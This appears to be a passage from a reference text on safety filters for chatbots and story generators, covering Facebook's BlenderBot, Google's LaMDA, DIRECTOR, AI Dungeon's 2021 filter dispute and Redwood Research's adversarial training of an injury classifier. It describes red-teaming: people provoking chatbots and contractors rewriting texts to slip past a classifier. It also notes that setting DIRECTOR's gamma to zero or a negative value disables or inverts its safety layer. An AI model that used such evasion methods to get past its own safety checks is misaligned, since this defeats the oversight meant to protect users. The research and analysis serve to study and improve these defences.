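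Some unsafe replies contained nothing that looked offensive on its own. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the best safety classifier let this through. Banning words was even less effective. With a list of banned words, BlenderBot could still write offensive sentences out of harmless words, so a classifier flagged 8% to 9% of its replies to Reddit conversations, compared with 10% without the list.

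### Filtered conversations and trained-in safety

Xu, Ju and their co-authors also tested two ways of filtering the Reddit data before training. One removed a reply if the classifier flagged it or the conversation before it. The other removed everything by an author if the classifier flagged more than 12% of that author's posts. To save computation, they tested these filters on models with 400 million parameters and used only automatic evaluations.

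Removing individual replies left 70% of the data and reduced the share of flagged responses to Reddit conversations from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing authors left only 30% of the data but reduced the share less, to 11.1%. Many people who are usually polite sometimes write something offensive. Removing authors misses those posts and also deletes every harmless post by the removed authors. After fine-tuning on the friendlier conversations, the two models were about equal, at 6.8% and 6.4%.

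Neither filter made the models worse at predicting polite conversation, whereas DeepMind's strictest data filter had clearly weakened its model. But Facebook's test was narrower. It used small talk between crowdworkers, so it would not have revealed a loss of knowledge on other subjects.

If insults are filtered out of its training data, a chatbot doesn't learn how to answer users who insult it. The Facebook models often copied words from the user's message, so even a model trained on clean data could repeat the abuse it received. Facebook therefore kept the offensive messages in the training data and changed the replies.

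The built-in approach did much better in automatic tests than in human evaluations. Fine-tuning reduced the share of replies to Reddit conversations that the classifier flagged from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the model changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies. The version with safety built in from the start changed the subject 97.2% of the time, and the classifier flagged almost none of its replies. But people found only 68.3% of its replies acceptable in the provocation test. It had learned to deflect the kind of hostility common on Reddit, but many of the crowdworkers' questions were different.

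A related method trained the model on replies labeled with a style, such as "calm" or "cruel", so that users could later request one. With "calm", the flagged share of replies to Reddit conversations fell from 16.1% to 3.8%, and with "cruel" it rose to 85.9%. Style labels give much more control over what the model writes than a filter does, but anyone who can set the label can also request cruel replies. The calm style didn't help when people tried to provoke the model. They accepted 60.0% of its replies with that style and 62.2% with no style set.

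### Should the safety check be separate?

The Facebook researchers' main argument for a separate classifier is that a developer can improve it without changing the chatbot, then attach the new version to any chatbot. A developer can also change the classifier's threshold immediately. The built-in method has a similar setting, the proportion of deflections in the training data, but changing it requires retraining the chatbot. As the researchers raised that proportion in steps, the share of replies to Reddit conversations that were flagged fell from 7.5% to 0.9%, while the share that were deflections rose from 0.2% to 66.1%.

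Facebook's researchers objected to a separate safety classifier mainly because anyone who has the model can run it without the classifier. This matters most when a developer publishes a model, as Facebook did. A second model also takes memory and computation and makes the system harder to share. The researchers thought a chatbot should eventually understand for itself that what it is saying is unsafe.

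These results gave developers who ran a chatbot on their own servers good reason to prefer the separate classifier, because it worked better and users couldn't remove it. The choice was harder for a published model, because the built-in version was weaker but would still provide some protection if someone ran the model without the classifier.

### How LaMDA scored and ranked its replies

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google chatbot models with up to 137 billion parameters. LaMDA rejected candidate replies that scored poorly on safety and ranked the rest by quality. The same model wrote the replies and scored them.

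The first step was to collect labels. Crowdworkers and volunteers held about 8,000 conversations with a LaMDA model, containing 48,000 turns. Some chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics, and others tried to make the model break its rules. The rules covered slurs, sexual descriptions and instructions for violence, but they went well beyond toxicity to include medical and financial advice, the promotion of alcohol or gambling, conspiracy theories and taking sides in politics. Three other workers checked each reply, which counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation.

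Workers held another 6,400 conversations for the quality ratings. Thoppilan and colleagues give the number of turns as 121,000 in one place and 61,000 in another. Five people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and three had to agree. A reply could count as specific only if it was sensible, and as interesting only if it was specific. Specificity and interest were included because cautious replies tend to be sensible. A simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" gives sensible replies 70% of the time.

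The second step was to train LaMDA to predict these judgements. Each training example consisted of a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality, followed by the workers' verdict as a 0 or 1. To score a new reply, the program appends the name of the quality and reads off the probability that LaMDA gives to the desired digit. This takes little extra computation, because LaMDA has already processed the conversation and the reply while writing and only has to process a few more tokens.

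When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. The program drops every candidate whose safety score is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

quality = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and shows the reply with the highest total. The researchers chose the weight of 3 because it worked well for all their measures. Here is how it would rank four candidates with made-up scores, if the safety threshold were 0.8:

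| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.15 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.85 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.40 |

Candidate D has the highest quality but fails the safety test, so the program shows B. A is the safest and most sensible, but it is bland and would suit almost any conversation. C is more interesting than B but makes less sense. Once a reply passes the safety threshold, extra safety doesn't raise its ranking, so the system doesn't always choose the most cautious answer.

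The researchers also used the scores to filter training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from LaMDA's original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well on safety and quality, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like those. This resembles training a model on its own accepted outputs, which a later section covers.

### What the labels gained

With this training, filtering and ranking, the largest model's share of safe replies rose from 88.0% to 94.6%, so unsafe replies fell by more than half. The test used 1,458 turns from conversations where people had tried to provoke the model. On a separate set of ordinary conversations, sensible replies rose from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific ones from 49.8% to 77.1%, and interesting ones from 15.8% to 23.2%.

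Without the labels, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%. With the labels and further training to use a search engine, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 93.8%.

Thoppilan and colleagues did not measure filtering, ranking and fine-tuning separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Having several candidates can't explain the whole gain, because the untreated model also generated 16 candidates for each reply. It chose among them by probability and length, which have little to do with whether people find a reply safe or interesting.

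The results also depend on who did the labelling and testing. Everyone who took part in the safety conversations and ratings was in the United States, and the researchers say that most people who tried to break the model found common problems rather than rare ones. The provocative test conversations came from the same collection as the training labels, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

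### What ranking adds to rejection

A classifier that only rejects replies does not distinguish among the acceptable ones. Facebook's safety layer could block offensive replies but could not make the chatbot more interesting, and the chatbot's engagingness scores stayed about the same. LaMDA's ranking also lets developers favor replies with qualities they want. In a version that recommended music, the researchers ranked replies higher if they contained a YouTube link, which made links more common without further training.

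Ranking can only help if the model has written a good candidate. About 9% of replies from the music version of LaMDA contained no recommendation, and about 7% contained a broken link. Ranking replies with links higher favors broken links as much as working ones, and it has no effect when none of the candidates contains a link.

Ranking can't correct a factual mistake that appears in every candidate reply, so Google's researchers also trained LaMDA to look up the claims in its draft and rewrite the reply. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a reply claiming that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, though his career was almost over when she first exhibited. After searching, it replaced the claim with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

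Scoring replies one at a time also misses faults that appear only across many replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely mentions women as chief executives when it talks about management. No single reply breaks a rule, so the filter rejects none of them.

The developer's control was also coarse because LaMDA combined all its safety rules into one score. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications could use different thresholds, but changing the threshold loosens or tightens every rule together. A wine shop that wanted its chatbot to recommend a bottle would also have to loosen the filtering of slurs. The researchers call this a key limitation and say that many applications might need finer control.

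BlenderBot and LaMDA are several generations out of date, but models that score candidate replies are still in use. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested for dialect bias in 2025 can be used to choose among replies, as LaMDA's quality scores were, though they learn from comparisons rather than yes-or-no judgements.

### Director: scoring each token as the model writes

A ranking system can only choose among finished replies, all of which may be bad. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) puts the classifier inside the chatbot so that it can influence every word. Arora did the work at Meta AI, as Facebook's research laboratory was by then called.

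Beside the layer that gives every token its probability, Director has a second one, which estimates for every token how likely the text is to remain acceptable if that token comes next. Both layers use the same internal state, so one pass through the model gives both sets of numbers. The program combines them as

new probability ∝ p(token) · c(token)^γ

where p is the language model's probability, c is the classifier's estimate, and γ sets the strength of the classifier. This resembles the DExperts formula from the previous section, but it doesn't need two more language models.

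Arora and colleagues illustrate this with the words "I like sports, but dislike". The language model gives "sports" a probability of 0.25, "you" 0.22 and "the" 0.20. The classifier gives "sports" 0.05 because it would contradict the start of the sentence, "you" 0.05 because it would be rude, and "the" 0.99. With γ = 1, multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0125 for "sports", 0.011 for "you" and 0.198 for "the", so "the" is about 16 times as likely as "sports". With γ = 5, the value the researchers used for safety, "the" is more than two million times as likely.

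Facebook researchers trained Director on ordinary conversations and messages labelled safe or unsafe, then had it respond to toxic comments from Wikipedia. They compared it with the same 400-million-parameter chatbot, both alone and with a separate classifier ranking its candidate replies. Another classifier-guided method, FUDGE, used a separate model to rescore the ten most likely tokens at each step.

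| Method | Replies judged safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Separate classifier ranking candidates | 74.6% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.32 |

Word overlap with human replies in friendly conversation, a rough measure of quality, stayed nearly the same for all four. On a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, the separate classifier reached 66.6% and Director reached 86.2%.

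The ranking classifier had an advantage in this test because the researchers used the same model to judge the results. It still failed on about a quarter of the prompts, most likely because every candidate was unsafe. The candidates came from beam search, which keeps the most probable versions of a reply, and these tend to be similar. A system might have done better if it had sampled more varied candidates, or if it had changed the subject when nothing passed, as Facebook's earlier system did. The result shows the limits of ranking without a fallback, but it is weaker evidence against separate filters in general.

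On a second task, avoiding contradictions, the plain chatbot already passed 77.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the separate classifier and 92.1% for Director. The gap between these two was much smaller than on the safety task, which would be expected if ranking works best when the model already writes some acceptable candidates.

Human raters judged fewer replies safe than the classifier did. They rated 107 of 150 Director replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the plain chatbot's (36%). They did not rate the separate classifier's replies, so Director's lead over it is based only on automatic scores. Director's replies also tended to be more conciliatory and were sometimes less relevant. For example, it answered one furious message by apologising and saying it hadn't meant to hurt anyone's feelings.

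Facebook's worry that the classifier could be removed still applies when it is built into the generator. Setting γ to 0 turns the classifier off and leaves an ordinary language model. By the same formula, a negative γ would favour the tokens that the classifier scores as unacceptable. Director gives whoever runs the model more control over what a chatbot writes than ranking does.

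## AI Dungeon's filter for sexual content

In April 2021 Latitude, a start-up in Utah, switched on a filter in AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. People were already playing the game in private, whereas Facebook and Google tested their filters on people they had recruited to talk to a chatbot. Latitude wanted to stop the game from producing sexual stories about children. The filter also blocked many harmless stories, and the model still wrote some of the scenes that Latitude was trying to prevent.

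### The game before the filter

The version that made AI Dungeon popular, in December 2019, ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released for anyone to use. Nick Walton, the game's creator, had fine-tuned it on adventure stories, including about 30 megabytes from a website where amateurs publish interactive fiction. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. Latitude paid to send it story text and get back a continuation. Walton (2020) wrote on Twitter that Latitude had fine-tuned this model too. It had therefore learned from OpenAI's web text and Latitude's stories, and Latitude could change only the stories.

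AI Dungeon had word filters from early on. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes a function in the open-source version that replaced listed words with asterisks unless someone turned it off, but left the scene otherwise unchanged. Latitude later added an optional "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some players found that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. This is an expected effect of a word filter, since passages that describe the same events in different words still pass.

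The model also wrote sexual scenes that nobody had asked for. Wired mentions players who tried to mount a dragon and got a sexual scene instead. Players reported from the early months that the game sometimes put children into sexual scenes. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but had exempted Latitude.

### The filter of 26 April

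Sources disagree about whether OpenAI or Latitude first raised the problem that led to the filter. Wired reported that a new monitoring system at OpenAI had revealed that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. According to Latitude's 2023 help page, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude noticed that players were publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI. Utah Business, which interviewed Walton two months before the filter was introduced, also reported that OpenAI raised the concern.

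Latitude says that OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such stories, a change Latitude supported. It says OpenAI let it either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own because it feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down. That option may not have lasted long, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in early May that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

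Latitude switched its filter on as a test on 26 April, without telling the players. Some saw only the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say." The next day Latitude said that it was targeting sexual content involving minors, and promised to keep supporting sexual stories about consenting adults, as well as violence and profanity.

The filter often blocked the wrong text. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off. One player told Vice, in *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word appeared, and had blocked a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye before work. According to screenshots other players posted, the filter also missed text it should have caught. TechSpot reproduced a complaint that the model was still producing sexual material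 about children.

No one published error rates, so it is hard to tell how common these mistakes were. Screen Rant (2021) wrote in June that false positives were the exception and that the system mostly worked. Latitude later called the filter "poorly executed" and said that even players who understood the policy had trouble writing stories because of all the false positives.

The task was difficult because much of the permitted text resembled the banned text. A player who had found a security flaw in the game downloaded several hundred thousand adventures and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex. Children and ages also come up in ordinary adventures. A filter has to identify who is doing what to whom, and the laptop example suggests that Latitude's filter was reacting to words and numbers. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes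 the filter as a blocklist, although Latitude referred in its announcement to a model it was trying to improve.

### Automatic bans and human readers

A false positive could get a player banned as well as block a passage. The first version of the system issued bans automatically, and Latitude admits that some were mistakes.

Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. If the flag looked correct, they could go on to read the player's other stories; otherwise they stopped. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases", but it changed the experience of playing for many people. One player who used the game to work through having been sexually abused as a child compared the change to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

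A developer can't find out which flags are wrong unless someone reads the flagged text, which in a private writing tool means reading what people wrote for themselves. Latitude said it did this partly to improve its system, and says that OpenAI's rules required it to check stories manually. It later agreed with players that this invaded their privacy, and ended the practice in August 2021.

### Why players were banned for text they had not written

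Players discovered that some of the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning contained unsafe material. Latitude says it removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model "also contained unsafe data". The game therefore kept producing unsafe scenes, and Latitude banned some players for content the model had generated.

Latitude had reason to share the blame with a company it no longer relied on, and it gives no figures for how often the scenes appeared before and after the retraining. But its admission about its own data is embarrassing, which makes it more credible, and players had been reporting unprompted scenes since the game's early months. The explanation is also consistent with how fine-tuning works, since training on cleaner stories doesn't undo everything the base model learned from the web.

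A hypothetical calculation shows why a filter couldn't solve this problem. According to OpenAI's website at the time, the game had more than 20,000 players a day. If each took 50 turns, and the model wrote a banned scene unprompted once in 10,000 turns, it would write 100 such scenes a day. A filter that caught 90% of them would let 10 through and flag 90 players who had done nothing wrong. One that caught 99% would let only one through, but it would flag 99 innocent players. As long as a flag counts against the player, improving the filter's detection harms more innocent players. Making the model half as likely to write such scenes would halve both the misses and the wrongful flags.

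The player's words are hard to separate from the model's because, after each turn, the program adds the model's passage to the story and sends the story back to the model as the prompt for the next passage. One anonymous commenter on Techdirt's article claimed that players were suspended because, when they continued the story, the system treated the model's words as their input. A single comment is weak evidence, but the claim would explain the bans that Latitude describes.

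*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) criticises Latitude for holding players solely responsible for text they had written together with its model. It recommends that games with generative models set out who is responsible for the output at each stage. The AI Incident Database, which reprints the Wired article, lists the case under a title in which players "manipulated" the game. Some did, but others got such scenes without asking for them.

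### The leak of labelled stories

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI was building a classifier and had sent stories to a data-labelling company, which used another company, Taskup. A Taskup contractor, whose job was to label text so that OpenAI could identify sexual content involving children, posted the excerpts. Latitude says it neither knew that OpenAI had shared the stories nor gave permission.

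The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it. Latitude thinks a player may have typed real names and places into an adventure, and removing account details from a story before labelling wouldn't remove them. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor. Latitude delayed telling its players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its announcements, and later called the delay a mistake.

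The leak shows that more realistic labelled examples are more likely to contain something a person never meant to share, a risk that accuracy figures don't measure. A classifier for AI Dungeon needs examples of what players and the model write, because Wikipedia comments look nothing like a fantasy story. Facebook had paid crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot, so they knew they were producing research data, whereas AI Dungeon's players thought they were writing in private.

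Labelling also affects the people who read the text. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya to help build a filter for its GPT models, as Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes.

### Sending flagged requests to another model

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Until then, players could not continue when a request triggered OpenAI's filter. Under the new arrangement, according to the announcement quoted by Techdirt, "those requests will be handled by our own AI models." Latitude's own content policy still applied, but players no longer had to follow OpenAI's broader rules in every scene.

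OpenAI's filter may have been as inaccurate as before, but its mistakes now did less harm. If it wrongly flagged a sword fight, the player still got the next part of the story. The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does with the rejected request, so a developer can tolerate more false positives when the fallback is good. Some laboratories now handle flagged requests in a similar way (see the section on classifiers that guard frontier models).

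Latitude warned players that its own models would process requests more slowly. The writing probably got worse too. An undated Latitude roadmap lists a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, among the company's models. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. The roadmap doesn't link GPT-J to the flagged requests, but a model of that size would have been a step down for players who had praised GPT-3's storytelling. The filter could therefore still spoil a scene it had flagged by mistake, because a weaker model would continue the story.

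Other developers have had the same difficulty with a supplier's filter. For *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), researchers had people play a game that ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's content filters disrupted some players' combat scenes, which often involved violent descriptions. The researchers suggested running a model without such a filter on a private server, similar to what Latitude had done with its flagged requests.

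### Thresholds that players set

Latitude has since changed its main model supplier and no longer depends on a single supplier. It also replaced the old safe mode, because players who had turned it on still ran into uncomfortable scenes. The replacement came with Phoenix, a new version of the game that was in public use by October 2023, according to Latitude's *Product Updates*.

In the new system described in Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, the game sends the model's output to Hive, a company that sells content classifiers, and Hive returns a safety score. The game compares the score with a threshold that depends on the player's setting. If the text fails, the game either provides a different output or tells the player that there was a problem.

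Players choose among three filter levels. Safe, the default, is roughly equivalent to a PG film, Moderate to PG-13 and Mature to R. Players must confirm that they are at least 18 to choose Mature. The levels apply to what the model writes. A separate setting controls which published stories appear in searches, so someone can write explicit stories without having to see other people's.

Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* adds that the game generates several responses to each input, so that it can use another if one fails. Players see an error notice only when the system can't find an acceptable response, which Latitude says is rare. This should happen more often when the setting and the story conflict, such as when a player opens a Mature scenario with the setting on Safe, because the scenario will push the model towards text that the filter rejects.

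Players can choose a filter level, which LaMDA's users couldn't do, but each level covers sexual, hateful, violent and "triggering" content together. Someone who wants bloody battles without sex can't choose a level that allows only the battles. Latitude also publishes no error rates for the levels, so players can't tell how much acceptable text they lose by choosing Safe.

Latitude keeps one boundary in place at every level. It calls this the "Walls Approach", and it is meant to keep the model from producing text that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude no longer bans players for hitting this boundary in a private single-player story, so the system can block a scene without determining whether the player or the model caused it.

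Latitude says that Hive deletes the stories after scoring them and doesn't use them for training. This protects players from another leak, but it also prevents Hive's classifier from learning from its mistakes on their stories. Latitude still needs some examples to improve its own filter. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that a player who thinks the filter has wrongly detected sexual content involving minors can press a button to continue, which sends the story for anonymous review. But Latitude promises on its content moderation page that humans never review such cases. Its 2026 page *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff read players' inputs only with permission or when players submit feedback. If the button counts as feedback, a player can correct a false positive only by giving up some privacy.

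### A filter's notice and a model's refusal

The page on safety settings also explains how players can tell whether Latitude's filter or the language model has stopped a story. If a popup appears with a message that the content isn't supported, the filter has blocked the text. If the story itself contains a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue", the language model wrote it.

Latitude calls such a refusal a hallucination caused by "censored training data", though hallucination usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. A more likely cause is that the model's developer trained it to refuse certain requests, and it treated part of the story as one of them.

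The model generates the refusals, so loosening the filter's threshold doesn't change how often it refuses. A safety classifier wouldn't remove them either, because a polite apology contains nothing unsafe. A system that kept the safest of several candidates might keep the apology instead of the story. To remove refusals, Latitude would need to change the model or the prompt, or add a second classifier that detects them.

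Without a notice, players may not know that a filter is involved. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romances with AI companions, cites a user who asked whether the company had strengthened its filter that month. Other users thought their companion's personality had changed when it became less sexual. A popup at least tells players that the company's software has intervened, so they know where to complain.

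### What the player, Latitude and OpenAI could control

| Period | Player | Latitude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2021 | Safe mode; removing unwanted passages | Fine-tuning data and word filters | Base model and access to it |
| April to August 2021 | Rewording a story, or leaving | Its own filter, bans and human review | Content policy, base model and access to it |
| After the August change | Continuing after a flag, with a weaker or slower model | Its own models and content policy | Which requests its models answered |
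| Present design | One of three levels | The fixed boundary, and the choice of models and classifier | Little, since it is no longer the main supplier |

OpenAI had the most power in the spring of 2021, because it could cut off the model. But it couldn't choose what the model wrote in a given story, and it found the problem through monitoring only after players had received the text. Latitude could block a passage or ban a player, but it couldn't retrain the base model. With the August change, OpenAI gained firm control over the use of its own models but gave up control over what players read.

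Players had little say over the filter, but they could leave the game. Its rating in Google's app store had fallen from as high as 4.8 to 2.6 when Utah Business reported on the dispute. A new competitor, NovelAI, attracted more than 6,000 people to its Discord server within days, before it had released a test version. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI could not filter or withdraw.

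## Redwood Research's attempt at a filter that never misses an injury

Latitude built its filter in a hurry and never published how often it failed. In August 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, began a project to build a filter that never let through a sentence in which someone gets hurt. By contrast with Latitude, Redwood chose an artificial task, spent months on one classifier and measured its misses as closely as it could.

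In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries in fiction, which do little harm, as a stand-in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must not cause even once. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one but don't have the resources to check everything a system produces. People might label tens of thousands of outputs during training, and the system would then have to be right on hundreds of millions.

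### The story task

The system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce an injury. The researchers fine-tuned the generator, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on fan fiction. They accidentally used only the first files in an alphabetical list, so a large share of the training stories were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted too, and so did news that an earlier injury was worse than the reader had reason to expect. The full rules ran to eight pages, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* They covered injuries to vampires but not to skeletons or AIs.

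The filter classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT-style model for analysing text, with 304 million parameters. Its first training set contained 166,210 labelled texts, each a prompt with a generated continuation. Only about 2.4% of random continuations contained an injury, so the researchers favoured passages likely to lead to one, which raised the share to 10%. They treated every text that a labeller marked "unsure" as containing an injury, to make the classifier cautious.

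They then looked for texts that the classifier got wrong, added them to the training data and trained it again, a method known as adversarial training. There were three rounds:

- In the first, contractors wrote injurious texts that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 texts.
- In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those texts, and people labelled the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514.
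- In the third, contractors rewrote existing texts with the help of software that Redwood had built. This added 4,904.

Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers to see what each round contributed, one trained on the first dataset alone and one for each stage after that. The researchers removed an ordinary text for every new one they added, so all four classifiers were trained on the same number of texts, and any difference between them would come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

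### How readers set the threshold

A filter that rejects everything never misses an injury, so the researchers used readers' judgements of quality to limit how strict the threshold could be. Contractors compared pairs of continuations from the unfiltered generator and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. For any threshold, the researchers could then calculate how often the texts it would accept had won. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering did no harm to quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the win rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

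For all four classifiers this came to about 0.2%. The score is not a true probability of injury, partly because the researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times in training, which raises scores. They confirmed the quality estimate by comparing filtered and unfiltered continuations of 5,000 prompts. They also tested the classifiers on 100,033 random texts, 2,447 of which were injurious.

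| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless texts rejected | Quality (50% = no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset only | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| After round one | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| After round two | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| After round three | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Redwood's final classifier rejected about as many harmless texts as the made-up filter at the start of this reference, but missed only about 0.08% of unwanted texts, compared with 2% for the made-up filter. If its error rates were the same on the prompt where 90% of generations are unwanted, it would reduce the unwanted share of the texts shown from 19% to about 1%.

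During rejection sampling, the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of proposed continuations, about twice the rate for random texts. Difficult prompts cause the difference, because they need many more draws. Suppose 80% of draws pass on 90 prompts and 10% pass on 10 difficult prompts. If the generator writes one continuation for each prompt, the filter rejects 27 of the 100. Getting an accepted continuation for every prompt takes about 212 draws, and the filter rejects 112 of them, or 53%.

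The quality score of 49.4% is an average over passages of fan fiction, most of which are not fight scenes. A filter that lost every comparison on 1.2% of prompts and did not reduce quality on the rest would get the same score. On some prompts, the system gave up after 100 rejected draws, which counted as a loss. These included a prompt about the smell of blood and rotting flesh and another in which a character says that someone died in his arms. A novelist writing a battle would probably find the filter much more of a nuisance than the average suggests.

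The task also allowed a strict threshold with little loss of quality. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler agreed that a story can continue in many equally good ways, so the system can usually find a harmless one. He expected a strict threshold to reduce quality more on tasks where the text has to reach a particular result.

### What two misses in 2,447 can establish

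Two misses are enough to rule out a bad classifier, since a true miss rate of 1% should have produced about 24 in this test, but they are too few to measure precisely how good the classifier is. By the usual calculation for rare events, two misses are compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 340.

The test also can't show whether the three rounds made the classifier better or worse on ordinary stories. Even if they had halved the miss rate, the expected result would have been only one fewer missed text. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this limit, reporting that their best and worst classifiers differed by one miss among 100,000 labelled examples.

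How often the whole system shows an injury is a separate question, and the one that matters to a reader. Counting the misses among accepted texts gives a biased answer, because prompts on which few texts pass rarely appear in the count, although the real system keeps drawing texts for them until one passes. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each accepted text by 1 divided by its prompt's acceptance rate, which they estimated from 100 further draws. If one draw in 20 passes on a prompt, an accepted text from that prompt counts 20 times.

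With the weights, an estimated 0.0030% of outputs contained an injury under the first classifier and 0.0022% under the last, compared with about 2.4% without any filter. Filtering reduced injuries roughly a thousandfold. Nearly all of that reduction came from the first dataset and the strict threshold, before anyone had searched for failures.

The confidence interval for the final figure runs from 0 to 0.0056%, and Ziegler and colleagues think it is too narrow. The weights add up to about 100,000, the number of prompts. A single missed injury on a prompt where only 1% of draws pass would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, to about 45 times the reported figure. The test might easily have contained no such cases even if they occur in use.

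Labels have errors too. Two people labelled each test text and disagreed on 391, far more than the number of misses. A third person settled those cases, but if both labellers and the classifier overlooked an injury, the miss would count as a success. The final classifier's two misses were debatable. In one, a character tells another that he didn't look so good when they last met, which could refer to an injury, an illness or drunkenness. In the other, a remark about a past life implies that someone once died.

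A larger test would help, but the cost rises quickly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a million contains an injury, a developer would have to check about three million outputs and find no injuries. Redwood Research estimated that labelling 30,000 texts costs about $10,000, so labelling three million would cost about $1 million. Showing that the filter is ten times more reliable would cost ten times as much.

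### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Another measure is how long people take to find a failure when they are trying. Contractors using Redwood's software took 13 minutes on average to find one in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the software, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed in both cases.

Redwood Research compared the cost of finding a failure by random sampling, $10,000, with the cost of the contractors' time when they searched for one deliberately, $8. A commenter objected that Redwood was crediting the software with savings that any deliberate search would achieve. The contractors' times support the objection, since the software made the contractors less than twice as fast.

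Measuring how long contractors took to find a failure revealed a weakness that testing on random outputs couldn't. The classifier missed an injury only about once in 30,000 ordinary outputs, but a contractor with no special expertise could defeat it several times in a morning.

But the times depend on who is searching and what counts as success. Most of the texts that contractors got past the later classifiers were borderline and only implied an injury. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign of progress, although it was based on one researcher's ratings of ten texts per classifier. Another member of the team took about an hour to find a text in which a character unmistakably dies. The contractors' 26 minutes therefore didn't show that the classifier was safe against serious failures.

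### The team withdraws its optimism

In May 2022, Redwood Research first presented the results as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the danger from deceptive AI systems. It later wrote in a note at the top of that announcement that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results".

The team gave its reasons that September. It had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not made random failures rarer. Blatant failures also remained. After the paper came out, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to find another unmistakable death that the classifier scored at 0.10%, below the threshold.

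The classifier had also failed to learn the hard examples. About two thirds of the round-three texts that the team had held back from training were injurious. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of them harmless. It could still reject such texts in use, because the threshold there was 0.18% and a score of 1% was enough. So the training seems to have raised the scores of these texts slightly without teaching the classifier to recognize the injuries. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to detect signs that someone had rewritten a text, which would explain why it improved against the same kind of search but not on ordinary stories.

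Some of this came from how the team ran the project. It asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury. This rewarded borderline cases, so the training data included few blatant failures. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the round-three texts, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. For these reasons, the team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails, either.

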